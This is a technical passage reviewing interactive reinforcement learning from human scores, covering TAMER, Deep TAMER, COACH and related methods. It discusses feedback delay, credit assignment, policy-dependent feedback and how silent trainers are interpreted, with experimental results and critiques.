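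| *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* | one step, just over 1 s | it worked for this task and these trainers |
| Warnell and colleagues, Deep TAMER | any delay from 0.2 to 4 s, equally likely | a choice that beat one alternative in a small comparison |
| Zhang and colleagues, GUIDE, Bowling | fixed 2 s | the researchers' own trials |
| Zhang and colleagues, GUIDE, mazes | fixed 1 s | the researchers' own trials |

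The longest delays in the table are far too long to be reaction times. In Bowling, trainers tended to wait until they saw how many pins fell, so their scores came 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that decided the result. Warnell and colleagues found this when they compared two densities. Nine people trained agents with a uniform density up to 4 seconds, and eight used one that Knox and Stone had suggested in 2009, which peaks at about 0.3 seconds and then falls. The agents with the uniform density did better. It gives more than half of the credit to the period from 2 to 4 seconds, compared with less than 1% under Knox and Stone's density.

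Delay thus has at least two parts: the time until the trainer can see how an action turned out, and the time the trainer needs to react. Only the reaction time is roughly the same in every task. Even within one game, such as bowling, a trainer who scores the throw itself will need different delay settings from one who waits to see how many pins fall.

A wide range avoids the worst mistakes but spreads every score over many time steps. At the 20 frames per second that Warnell and colleagues used, a range of 3.8 seconds covers 76 time steps, each with a credit of about 0.013. Their method, Deep TAMER, also uses the credits differently. TAMER minimises the squared difference between the score and the weighted average of the predictions, (h − Σ cᵢĤᵢ)², whereas Deep TAMER minimises a weighted sum of separate squared differences, Σ cᵢ(h − Ĥᵢ)². If two steps each have a credit of 0.5 and the score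 is 1, TAMER's error is zero when the model predicts 1 for both steps, but also when it predicts 2 for one and 0 for the other, so the model can still learn from later scores which step earned the praise. Deep TAMER's error is zero only if both predictions are 1. Warnell and colleagues thought that this better reflected how people score individual actions, but they changed several other things at the same time and didn't test it separately.

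The COACH robot's 0.198 seconds is only where the credit begins, so the credit can still cover much of the 0.2 to 0.8 seconds that MacGlashan and colleagues cite. For ordinary scores of +1 and −1, each older step gets 5% less credit than the step after it. With a decision every 33 milliseconds, the credit per step halves about every 0.45 seconds, and roughly 60% of the total falls between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds before the score.

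Zhang and colleagues consider a constant delay reasonable for GUIDE, whose trainers score every step. They say that delays vary between tasks and people, but they used the same delay settings for all 50 trainers. In the mazes, they set GUIDE's delay to 1 second but gave the version of Deep TAMER they compared it with a range from 0.2 to 1 second, which averages 0.6. If 1 second was right, their Deep TAMER was assigning most scores to actions taken after the ones the trainers were scoring.

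A wrong delay density can cancel the benefit of the scores. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) replaced the human with a program so that they could set the true delay. The program watched an agent in a small maze and gave +1 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other move. A score arrived at once with a probability of 30%, one step late with 60%, and two steps late with 10%. A standard agent that added each score to the environment reward as if there were no delay therefore assigned 70% of the scores to the wrong step. The scores had helped this agent learn faster when they arrived without delay, but with delay it did about as well as an agent that got no scores.

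Arakawa and colleagues' own method deliberately used a wrong assumption, that delays of zero, one and two steps were equally likely, and still learned faster than the alternatives. It also kept the predicted scores separate from the environment reward, so its speed can't be attributed to the delay model alone. The experiment shows that the exact shape of the delay density may not matter much, but the true delay never fell outside the assumed range. It therefore didn't test what happens when a trainer takes 0.9 seconds and the program allows for 0.6.

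A robot can add its own delay. When Nexi chose a new action, it took time to slow down and speed up again, so the program had already started recording a turn while the trainer still saw the robot rolling forward. Scores then went to the wrong action even if the trainer reacted on time. Knox and colleagues lengthened every action, to 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for the others, so that the trainer could see each one clearly before it ended. When several actions had the same predicted score, the robot repeated its last action, which reduced the number of ambiguous changes. Knox, who did all the training, taught it five different behaviours this way. Nearly all the failed sessions failed because what the trainer believed was happening differed from what the program recorded.

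### Asking how late the reaction was

All of these systems fix the delay in advance. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, ask the person instead. They study imitation learning, in which an agent learns by copying an expert. The expert doesn't give scores, but watches the agent drive a simulated car and takes the controls when something goes wrong. As with live scores, the system has to work out which of the preceding actions caused the reaction.

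Experts may react late because they are distracted, or because they are waiting to see whether the agent will recover by itself. Zhu and colleagues expect this waiting to become more common as the agent improves and the expert trusts it more. If live trainers behave the same way, their delay will grow during a session, and a density that was accurate at the start will become inaccurate later.

After a takeover, the expert rates how serious the situation had become on a scale from 1 to 4. A 1 means a minor mistake, a 2 means a crash was likely within ten steps, a 3 means the situation was already critical, and a 4 means it was too late. The expert can also give these ratings after all the driving is over. Choosing one of four rough levels is easier than estimating a delay in seconds, which people do badly.

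The method turns these answers into comparisons between stretches of driving. Suppose the expert took over at level 3 in one stretch, and in another tolerated errors up to level 2 and never took over. The first stretch must have contained more error. If the levels were swapped, the stretches couldn't be ranked, because the expert might have let the same mistake pass in the second. A model then learns a cost for each action so that the total costs of the stretches agree with the comparisons. Harmless actions also occur in stretches without a takeover, so the model can learn to give them a low cost even if they happened just before the expert took over. TAMER's density can't do this because it assigns credit by timing alone.

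In the highway task, Zhu and colleagues' agents crashed or left the road in 34% of drives, compared with 85% for a standard method that only copies what the expert does after taking over. A method that treated the steps shortly before each takeover as bad and the others as good failed in every drive. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the answers about delay with the level of lateness they had asked the expert to aim for, the failure rate rose from 34% to 58%. The gains were smaller elsewhere. At an intersection with a difficult left turn, the failure rate fell from 45% to 40%, and the agents completed the turn about as often as before.

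In the same paper, a test with a simulated humanoid and a simulated expert measured the effect of delay itself. With the standard method and equal amounts of data, agents that learned from late takeovers earned about 20% less reward than agents that learned from prompt ones. This figure doesn't apply to live scoring, because a takeover also shows the agent what to do and a score doesn't. Asking afterwards might still work for live scoring, since a trainer could mark a sample of scores as prompt or late in much the same way.

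### "A moving target"

After credit assignment matches a score to an action, TAMER accepts the score as given. Knox and Stone doubted from the beginning that this was safe. In 2008 they stated as fact, citing Cobot, that people score inconsistently and raise their standards as performance improves. A year later they presented the claim only as an untested conjecture, writing that "intuition and some evidence" suggest that the trainer's function is "a moving target".

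Trainers' standards may loosen as well as tighten. Knox and colleagues had the impression that most trainers don't have one ideal policy in mind but accept any that seems good enough. They thought the set of acceptable policies could shrink if the agent does better than expected, which would lower the score for the same move over time, and grow if the trainer gets bored, which would raise it.

TAMER adapts to changes in the trainer's standards by giving recent scores more weight. Its step size, α, is constant, so each new score moves the prediction the same fraction of the way towards that score. Suppose that α is 0.1 and a trainer presses the approve key three times for a certain move on each of 20 occasions. Starting from 0, the prediction rises to about 2.6. Then the trainer gets stricter and presses the key only once for the same move. After 20 more scores, the prediction falls to about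 1.2, close to the new score of 1, whereas a plain average of all 40 scores would be 2.

This only works for moves that the trainer keeps scoring. Suppose a better move deserves a 2 by the new standard and the model correctly predicts 2, but it still predicts 2.6 for the old move. The agent will choose the old move. Five more scores of 1 would bring the old move's prediction below 2, and the agent would switch. But if the trainer has left or stopped pressing keys, the agent will keep choosing the worse move, because TAMER doesn't update its model when it receives no score.

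Letting old scores fade also changes the effect of praise. When the prediction is 2.6, a single press of the approve key gives an error of −1.6 and lowers the prediction, though by less than a press of the disapprove key would. A trainer who only becomes less enthusiastic about a good move therefore teaches the agent to avoid it. MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH to avoid this problem, after testing experimentally whether people's scores depend on how the agent has been behaving.

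## COACH: scores that depend on how good the agent already is

Cobot's users may have given fewer scores over time because they were scoring its improvement, or because they were getting tired. MacGlashan and colleagues ran an experiment that can distinguish between these explanations. Participants all scored the same step after about the same amount of scoring, but they had seen the agent behave differently beforehand.

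### One step, three histories

People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog on a grid. The dog was supposed to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Each person was told that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this from earlier training, and saw examples of what that meant. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares. Alright dogs avoided them but took a longer route, going left, then up, then to the goal. Good dogs took the shortest route that avoided the green squares.

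The dog moved one square at a time, and after each move the person set a slider from −50 to 50. The slider started each time at 0, labelled "Do Nothing". Each person scored three walks. MacGlashan and colleagues had programmed the walks in advance, so the scores had no effect on the dog. In the first two walks the dog was bad, alright or good, as announced. In the third, every dog took the alright route. The comparison uses only the first step of the third walk.

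| First two walks | Mean score | Median | Standard deviation | Test against 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad (the dog improves) | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Z = 1.71, p < 0.05, one-sided |
| Alright (the dog stays the same) | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Z = −3.15, p < 0.01, two-sided |
| Good (the dog gets worse) | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Z = −2.33, p < 0.05, one-sided |

The three groups differed overall (p < 0.01). The improving dog's scores differed from those of both other groups (p < 0.01 for each, after correction for multiple tests), but those two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

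The paper doesn't give the number of participants, but judging from the means, standard deviations and test results, there were probably only about 15 to 20 in each group. Participants also disagreed a lot. Half of those with an improving dog gave 24 or more, so the other half must have averaged below zero for the mean to be 9.8.

Still, the improving and steady groups' scores for an identical step are 28 points apart on a 100-point slider. Tiredness can't explain the gap, because everyone had already scored two walks.

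### The advantage

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that a score reflects how much better or worse an action is than what the agent usually does. This is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) averages the Q values of all actions in the state, weighted by how often the policy takes each one.

Suppose an agent can take three actions in some state, with Q values of 0, 5 and 10. These values stay fixed because the agent already behaves perfectly everywhere else. V is close to 0 if the agent nearly always takes the worst action in this state, and close to 10 if it nearly always takes the best one.

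| Action | Q | Advantage while the agent favours the worst action | Advantage once it favours the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Middle | 5 | +5 | −5 |
| Best | 10 | +10 | 0 |

The middle action earns praise at first and punishment later, although its consequences haven't changed. Praise for the best action also shrinks as the agent takes it more often. If the agent takes the best action with probability p and the worst action otherwise, V is 10p and the best action's advantage is 10(1 − p). The advantage is 5 when the agent takes the best action half the time, and 1 when it takes it nine times out of ten.

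Professional animal trainers learn to give feedback in much this way. They reward a rough attempt, stop rewarding it once the animal can do better, and gradually reduce praise for behaviour that has become a habit. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this saves the trainer effort and removes the need for a distinct end to training.

### The steady dog doesn't fit

The advantage explains the improving dog's scores. A dog that has been walking through green squares has a low V, so the first step of a detour around them is an improvement.

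The steady dog's scores are harder to explain. It takes the detour every time, so V nearly equals the detour's Q value and the advantage is about 0. Yet people gave it −18.3 on average, more than a third of the way to the harshest punishment. The formerly good dog should have received the lowest scores, since the detour was worse than its earlier behavior, but its mean was closer to zero than the steady dog's. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference in the predicted direction, but the data don't support the predicted order.

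The psychologists Ho, Cushman and colleagues offer a rival explanation in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). They argue that people use scores to tell a learner whether an action is correct, and expect the learner to work out the intended behaviour. They tested this by looking for positive reward cycles, which are harmless if the learner takes each score only as a sign that a step was right. People who expect the learner to maximise its rewards should avoid creating such cycles, or remove them.

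Across three sets of experiments, Ho and colleagues found that people strongly tend to use scores as signals. An earlier conference paper, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), found the same in two experiments with virtual animals. This tendency explains why people punished the steady dog, since the instructions asked for the fastest route and the detour was slower, but not why they praised the improving dog, whose detour was just as slow.

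The design of the dog experiment may also have affected the scores. People with a steady dog had already scored the detour twice, perhaps harshly, and then saw the dog take it again, which could naturally lead them to give a harsher score. People with an improving dog saw what looked like a response to their teaching. The scores may therefore partly reflect whether the dog seemed to be learning from the person scoring it.

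Trainers may instead compare an action with something between the agent's usual behaviour and the ideal. In the example above, a reference point halfway between V and 10 would give the middle action scores of 0, −2.5 and −5 for agents that usually take the worst, middle and best action. This would explain why trainers punished the steady dog, but it still predicts the lowest score for the formerly good one.

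The experiment is thus good evidence that scores depend on the agent's earlier behaviour, and much weaker evidence that they equal the advantage.

### How COACH uses a score

COACH stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In an actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions, and another (the critic) estimates whether each action turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH the trainer takes over the critic's job, so the program needs no reward model. Each score f changes the policy directly:

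θ ← θ + α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determines the policy, π(s, a) is the probability of action a in state s, and α is the step size. The gradient, ∇π(s, a), is the direction of change in θ that raises that probability fastest. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for common actions being scored more often.

Suppose an agent chooses among three actions with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, using the standard softmax rule, which turns a preference number for each action into a probability. If the trainer gives +1 to the least likely action and the step size is 0.1, that action's probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.22. Another +1 would raise it further, 0 would leave it unchanged, and −1 would lower it. A trainer can therefore reduce the praise for a good action from +3 to +1 and then stop scoring it without pushing the agent away from it, whereas the same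 reduction can push a TAMER agent away.

MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, if the scores satisfy this condition on average:

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

v(s) can be any number that depends on the state but not on the action. It drops out because the probabilities of all actions must add up to 1, so if some rise, others fall by the same total. On average, then, adding the same amount to every score in a state pushes the policy nowhere.

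The advantage is the special case in which v(s) = V(s), but COACH doesn't require it. A trainer who compares a steady dog with the ideal route and gives it −18 can still satisfy the condition if they use the same reference point for every other move the dog might make from that square. The experiment can't show whether people do this, because everyone scored the same first step in the third walk.

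The condition also requires differences between scores to match differences in long-term value, so a trainer who gives −1 to both a small detour and a disaster violates it. It is hard to meet partly because the Q values depend on what the agent will do next, which the trainer can only guess from its behaviour so far.

Trainers may also score in ways that have nothing to do with the advantage. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, considered trainers who give the immediate reward of each step, and trainers who give 1 for the right action and 0 for any other. They conclude that COACH can settle on a poor policy in both cases, because its updates ignore the discount factor. In their example, one route pays 4 and then 10, while another pays 10 at once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor below 0.6,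 the immediate 10 is worth more, but COACH would act as if the factor were 1 and go for the total of 14. (Their abstract extends the criticism to advantage scores, but their analysis accepts the original argument for those.)

Their variant, E-COACH, multiplies each update by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor and t is the number of steps since the episode began. They prove that it converges for all three kinds of scores if the trainer is perfectly consistent, but they tested it only with simulated scores. E-COACH also seems poorly suited to long sessions. With a discount factor of 0.99, a score given 300 steps into an episode counts only about 5% as much as one given at the start.

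### Simulated trainers and a real robot

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on a simulated grid, and ran each combination of algorithm and scoring method 99 times. A program supplied the scores. When it rewarded each correct action, Q-learning got caught in positive reward cycles, while TAMER did slightly better than COACH. When it gave the exact advantage under the learner's current policy, COACH did best. Q-learning was still doing badly after 100 episodes in 14% of runs, and TAMER never improved in 29%.

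COACH's win is unsurprising, since these scores met its condition exactly. TAMER's failures are also hard to interpret. According to the formula in the paper, the simulated TAMER added a fraction of each score to a running total and never compared the score with its prediction. The real TAMER makes that comparison, so the 29% is weak evidence about reward models fitted by regression. But Shah and colleagues, whose version of TAMER corrected its predictions, also found that it had difficulty with advantage scores. In principle, TAMER should work with these scores if its model is updated fast enough to track their changes, because the action with the highest advantage is always the best one to switch to.

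The robot trials used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. The trainer, one of the paper's co-authors, gave scores of +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder, each in less than two minutes, including the time to check that the behaviour worked. With TAMER, it learned the three simpler behaviours but did not learn the two that combined separately taught parts.

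One of these was to go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. After the trainer taught the cylinder half, TAMER had lost some of what it learned about the ball, and the robot drifted off course. In the other, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave +4. COACH spreads a +4 over a long stretch of past behaviour (the credit takes nearly four minutes to fall by half), so it covered the whole approach. TAMER can't reward such a long stretch, so its failure here had a different cause and is only weak evidence about policy-dependent feedback.

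To show the forgetting more clearly, MacGlashan and colleagues set up a task in which the robot had to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer first taught the robot, running TAMER, to stay still by pressing the reward button many times in quick succession, which added up to a large score. The trainer then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. When both objects were in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

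A single press gave a much lower score than TAMER predicted for staying, so TAMER lowered its prediction for staying below its prediction for driving forward. With COACH, any positive score for staying makes staying more likely.

The trainer knew how COACH worked and deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved, so these trials favoured COACH. They show that the problem can occur on a real robot, but not how often ordinary trainers would cause it.

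### Deep COACH

The TurtleBot's policy used hand-designed image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* introduced Deep COACH, which learns from the raw pixels of the game Minecraft. Before the trainer gave any scores, part of its neural network learned to compress and reconstruct 10,000 images from the game. The researchers then froze that part, so Deep COACH only had to train a small network on top of it from the trainer's scores.

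Two of the paper's authors taught the agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 scores. The original COACH, using the same compressed images, sometimes favoured one action so strongly that no number of scores could change its behaviour. Deep COACH avoids this by keeping the probabilities of its actions fairly even, so a few scores can change which action is most likely.

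Both trainers gave fewer scores as the agent improved. Fatigue is a less likely explanation here than in the five-month Cobot experiment, and in the patrol task the number of scores rose again when the agent briefly forgot what it had learned. On the way to the gold block, most scores were negative, whereas about 70% were positive in Sophie's Kitchen. This may be because the trainers knew the algorithm and had no need to encourage it.

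Deep COACH also stores short stretches of behaviour with their scores and learns from them repeatedly. Reusing scores is risky if they depend on the agent's policy at the time, because a +1 for a clumsy first attempt remains a +1 after the agent has learned something better. Deep COACH weights each stored action by how likely it is now compared with when the agent took it. If the agent sampled its actions from its policy, this weighting would cancel out the trainer's old reference point on average. But Deep COACH always takes the most likely action, to make its behaviour easier for the trainer to follow, so the cancellation isn't guaranteed.

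Late in the patrol task, the agent sometimes cut through the middle of the room after learning from a few stored stretches of experience, and usually recovered after some further updates. The paper attributes this to the general tendency of neural networks to forget. Outdated praise could also have contributed, but the experiment can't distinguish its effect from that of forgetting.

### What people believe the agent can do

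A person's judgement may depend on what they expect the agent to do in the future as well as what they have seen it do. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, tested this with comparisons of recorded driving instead of live scores. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one away from it. The short road is better if the trained car will drive perfectly, but much worse if it will occasionally swerve.

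One group first watched a video of the simulated car driving safely, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed the car driving legally along the same path, but in one it drove faster, with less room for error. Of 259 recruits, 146 passed the attention checks, and the analysis used 46 per group.

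People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than people who had seen the safe car (p = 0.015). The effect was small (Cliff's delta = 0.31), so if you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the crash would be more cautious about 65% of the time, ignoring ties. The group that saw no video didn't differ significantly from either of the others.

Dandekar and colleagues attribute this to people's beliefs about the car's ability. Written comments collected after the videos support this interpretation, because people who had seen the crash described the car as less capable. But the experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that watching a crash makes people value caution in any car. The analysis also kept only the answers people were extremely confident about, so the findings may not apply to less certain judgements.

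They model the person's judgement as an advantage under the policy the person expects the agent to follow after training. If that expectation is wrong, even careful judgements can mislead the agent. For a simplified case, they prove that an error of δ in the person's estimate of an action's long-term value lowers the trained agent's return by at most δ / (1 − γ). This limit is loose, since at γ = 0.99 it allows an error of 1 to lower the return by up to 100.

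A simulation shows how large the effect can be. An agent crossed a small grid with cliffs and took some share of its actions at random, and simulated judges compared its behavior based on what they assumed that share to be. When the agent never acted at random and the judges knew this, it earned 7.9 on average. When they thought it acted at random 30% of the time, it earned 1.7. Correct beliefs gave the best result at three of the four noise levels. The exception was the level where 10% of actions were random. There the agent earned 3.1 with judges who thought it never acted at random and 1.5 with judges who knew the true share.

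Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling people about an agent's known limitations, or regularly showing them its latest behaviour while they judge. A live trainer already sees the latest behaviour, but still has to guess how good the agent will eventually become.

### Keeping the scores as a fixed reward

COACH uses each score once and then discards it, but a reward model keeps rewarding the agent based on earlier scores, which causes problems if the trainer's reference point changes during the session.

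In the example with Q values of 0, 5 and 10, the middle action earns +5 while the agent favours the worst action and −5 once it favours the best. A reward model fitted equally to both periods predicts 0, which is wrong for both. If the trainer had also scored the other two actions equally often in both periods, the model would predict −5, 0 and 5 for the three actions. These are the true Q values minus 5, so their order and the gaps between them would still be right.

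A learning agent tries some actions more often in some periods than in others. Suppose it tries the middle action 10 times early on and earns +5 each time. It then discovers the best action, earns +10 for it five times, and starts choosing it regularly. The next 95 scores for the best action are 0, because the agent is now doing what the trainer expects. The best action's average is 50/100 = 0.5, so regression ranks the middle action, which averages 5, far above it. The trainer has made no mistake, but each further score of 0 for the best action makes the model worse.

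The damage depends on how the system records steps the trainer doesn't score. TAMER ignores them, so if the trainer stopped pressing keys, its prediction for the best action would stay high. A system that records a number at every step would include all 95 zeros.

Scores that depend on a policy would still make a sound reward if that policy never changed. In a task without randomness, the advantage can be written as

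A(s, a) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the task's own reward and s′ is the next state. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* reviews the standard result that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward, for any fixed function Φ that is zero at the end of the task, doesn't change which policies are best. Along any route, each state's Φ is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so everything cancels except a constant that depends on the starting state. If V belongs to a single policy, it can play the part of Φ. During live training V changes, and scores from different minutes contain different versions of it. The terms no longer cancel, and the mixture can favour a policy that is bad at the task.

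The review describes policy-dependent feedback as mathematically distinct from an ordinary reward and better represented as an advantage. It therefore classifies TAMER as replacing the task's reward, and COACH as guiding the policy without changing any reward. The dog experiment supports the distinction, but the steady dog's scores are a reason to doubt that an advantage is the right representation. If it isn't, a program can't recover a fixed reward just by estimating the agent's V at the time of each score and adding it to that score, because the trainer's baseline for comparison is unknown.

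## Deep TAMER: a neural reward model trained on minutes of feedback

Unlike COACH, Warnell and colleagues' Deep TAMER stores every score and learns from it many times. It needs this repetition because its reward model is a neural network that takes screen images as input and has far more weights to adjust than the 22 TAMER used for Tetris.

### From screen image to predicted score

In Atari Bowling, the state is the two latest game images in greyscale, each 160 by 160 pixels, or 51,200 numbers in all. A network can't learn to interpret that many numbers from a few hundred scores, so Warnell and colleagues split the reward model into two parts.

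The first part, the encoder, compresses the images to 100 numbers. As in Deep COACH, it learned to do this before the trainer gave any scores. Its training images came from an agent playing at random. Warnell and colleagues then froze its 76,035 parameters (adjustable numbers).

The second part turns the 100 numbers into a predicted score for each of four actions: up, down, bowl, or do nothing. It has two layers of 16 units, with roughly 2,000 parameters, and only these parameters change during the session.

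This saves a lot of human effort, but the encoder learned only to reproduce pixels. An object of 4 by 4 pixels covers about 0.06% of the image, so the encoder could lose it with almost no increase in error, even if the trainer is watching that object. The encoder may also do badly on screens that a random player rarely reaches, though this matters less in Bowling, where the screen looks much the same whoever is playing.

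Deep TAMER fits the second part by weighting each past step's error by its credit, which is nearly equal for the 76 or so steps in the window. Trainers gave a score about every 25 steps, so a typical step falls inside three windows and gets three labels. If the labels are +1, +1 and −1, the best-fitting prediction is about 0.33, whatever the trainer thought of that step.

The program updates the model immediately after each new score so the trainer can see an effect. Every ten steps, it also updates the model on a few old scores drawn at random from its store, along with the steps they might refer to. In 100 steps, the model gets about four updates from new scores and ten from stored ones. A 15-minute session at 20 steps a second therefore includes around 1,800 updates from stored scores.

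### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

In this version of Bowling, the player moves up or down to choose a position, releases the ball, and can make it spin once on its way to the pins. A perfect game is worth 270 points. Nine people each played two games and practised scoring an agent for ten minutes. Each then trained a new agent for 15 minutes, typically giving on the order of 1,000 scores.

Warnell and colleagues compared these agents with Double DQN and A3C, two algorithms that learn from the game's points, and had nine trainers use the original TAMER on the same images.

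| Method | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deep TAMER | 15 minutes, nine trainers | passed the trainers' average score after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's after 15 |
| Original TAMER | 15 minutes, nine trainers | no useful policy |
| Double DQN and A3C | 15 minutes of game points | no useful policy |
| Several deep reinforcement learning methods | days of game points | 35 to 70 points |

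The tester's score was probably about 154. *FRESH* (2020), a later method that combines human feedback with the game's points, averaged 187 in Bowling, reportedly 21.4% above a human expert.

Six of the nine Deep TAMER agents ended up playing better than the people who had trained them. This is less strange than it sounds, because it is easier to see that a throw was good than to make one. (Two games are also a rough measure of how well someone bowls.)

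The advantage over the agents trained on points is harder to interpret. Trainers tended to wait until the pins fell, so many of their scores must have carried mostly the same information as the points. But Deep TAMER by design credited each score to actions in the previous four seconds, while the other algorithms had to learn by trial and error which actions mattered.

Warnell and colleagues think the original TAMER failed because a weighted sum can't handle raw images. That is plausible, but Deep TAMER also added a store of old scores and a different loss, so the experiment shows that the combination works but not how much each part contributes. Apart from a small comparison of credit windows, they didn't test the parts separately because human data was too expensive.

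*Deep TAMER* also tested only one game. In *CREW* (Zhang, Ji and Chen, 2024), 50 recruits trained a version adapted to continuous actions. It learned a treasure hunt faster than standard reinforcement learning but did no better than standard methods at hide-and-seek.

### How much a thousand scores can teach

A thousand scores with 76 steps each make 76,000 training examples for fitting 2,000 parameters, but those examples contain only 1,000 human judgements. If the trainer presses the wrong key, all 76 copies of that score are wrong in the same way, so averaging over them removes none of the error.

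The images add little variety either, because neighbouring frames are a twentieth of a second apart and nearly identical. The model mainly needs throws that differ from one another and got different scores, so the number of useful examples is closer to the number of throws than to the number of frames.

The duplicates can also make a reward model look better than it is. If someone tested it on frames picked at random from the session, almost every test frame would have a near-copy in the training data. The model could do well on the test by memorizing the session, even if it couldn't predict the scores for positions the agent hadn't tried.

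*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* includes a Minecraft trial of Deep TAMER that shows some of these problems. On the easier task, walking to a gold block, the agent succeeded reliably after a few attempts, but early on it needed many scores before its behaviour changed. On the patrol task, it sometimes got stuck turning left and right. The credit windows of successive scores overlapped, so praise for a right turn could also be credited to the left turn just before it. In some trials the agent forgot what it had learned and never recovered, even though it was replaying old scores. Two designers of the rival method, Deep COACH, trained the agent and tuned the settings informally, so the trial is better evidence that these failures happen than of how often they do.

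*FRESH* uses several networks instead of one to estimate how confident its predictions are. This could help an agent recognise situations that the trainer never scored, though it can't supply the missing scores.

### What silence means

Deep TAMER, like TAMER, does not learn from the trainer's silence. A step that falls outside every score's window gets no label. This is safe if the trainer has looked away, but it discards information if the trainer stayed silent on purpose.

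A trainer's silence is often deliberate. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014), in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, sorted 227 trainers by how they responded to right and wrong actions. The largest group, 125 people, usually praised right actions and gave no response to wrong ones. Another 93 responded to most actions of both kinds, six mostly punished, and three rarely responded to anything.

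Suppose a trainer praises 80% of right actions and punishes 10% of wrong ones. Silence follows the other 20% of right actions and 90% of wrong ones. If the program's estimate that an action was right started at 50%, silence should lower it to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9), or about 18%. Silence from a trainer who mainly punishes should raise the estimate instead.

Loftin and colleagues wrote a program that infers the trainer's habit from actions whose correctness is already fairly clear, then uses it to interpret silence. They tested it with people from dog-training forums, who taught an animated dog to chase rats approaching from 12 directions. The dog learned the right move for every direction in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for a version that treated silence as uninformative. With 12 situations and four moves, the program soon has some clear cases. A reward model that takes screen images as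 input almost never gets exactly the same situation twice, so the trainer's habit would be harder to infer.

Another experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) had 26 people judge recorded moves in Pac-Man, and the people stayed silent 30% of the time. The agent learned better if it took silence as approval, even when the trainers had been told that silence would count as disapproval. But the recorded play was better than random, and labelling every move good also worked better than labelling every move bad. The benefit may therefore have come from the recordings rather than from what people meant by their silence.

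No single rule for interpreting silence would have suited both groups. The meaning of silence can also change within one session. A trainer may be silent at first because nothing deserves praise, and later because nothing needs correcting.

### Old scores that keep coming back

The original TAMER can adapt when the trainer's standard changes because old scores lose influence over time. Deep TAMER largely loses this ability because its store of scores has no size limit, and training is as likely to draw a score from the first minute as one from the last.

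Suppose the trainer gives a certain throw +1 on 30 occasions early on, and starts giving it −1 once the agent can do better. With a step size of 0.1, TAMER's prediction turns negative after seven disapprovals. A model that replays all the scores equally needs more than 30. (Deep TAMER would be slightly quicker than that, since each new score also gets an update of its own.)

Early scores are also replayed more in total, because they are in the store for longer and at first share it with few others. If scores arrive at a steady rate, one given a tenth of the way through the session will have been replayed more than three times as often by the end as one given halfway through.

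Deep COACH partly corrects for outdated scores by weighting stored actions. Deep TAMER does not correct for them, because it assumes that the trainer's scoring rule stays fixed.

Deleting old scores would let the model follow the trainer more closely, but there are few scores to begin with. Keeping only the last three minutes of a 15-minute session would leave about 200 of 1,000, and the agent would stop training on situations it hadn't met recently. In Bowling, keeping the old scores evidently did more good than harm. But the sessions were short, and trainers could judge by the pins that fell, a clearer standard than most tasks offer.

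### DQN-TAMER: delayed, missing and wrong scores

Arakawa and colleagues made the agent less dependent on its reward model. DQN-TAMER has two networks. One predicts the trainer's scores, as in Deep TAMER, and the other learns action values from the environment reward, using a neural-network version of Q-learning called DQN. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

α_q Q̂(s, a) + α_h Ĥ(s, a)

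Here Q̂ is the estimated action value and Ĥ is the predicted score. The weights α_q and α_h both start at 1, but α_h shrinks by 0.01% each step, so it halves about every 6,900 steps.

Suppose the trainer's scores wrongly favour action A over action B, with predictions of 1 and −1, while the action values are 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B. At first the totals are 1.2 and −0.5, and the agent takes A. It switches to B once α_h drops below 0.15, after about 19,000 steps. Bad scores can therefore slow the agent down for a long time, but they don't determine its final behaviour. This only works if the task has an environment reward, and many people who train agents by hand are trying to do without one.

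Besides the small maze, Arakawa and colleagues tested DQN-TAMER in Taxi, a game in which the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. Their simulated trainer delayed its scores and skipped some at random. Less frequent scores slowed every method, and Deep TAMER did particularly badly. When the scores stopped after 30 attempts, Deep TAMER stopped improving because it had nothing else to learn from, while DQN-TAMER kept improving from the environment reward.

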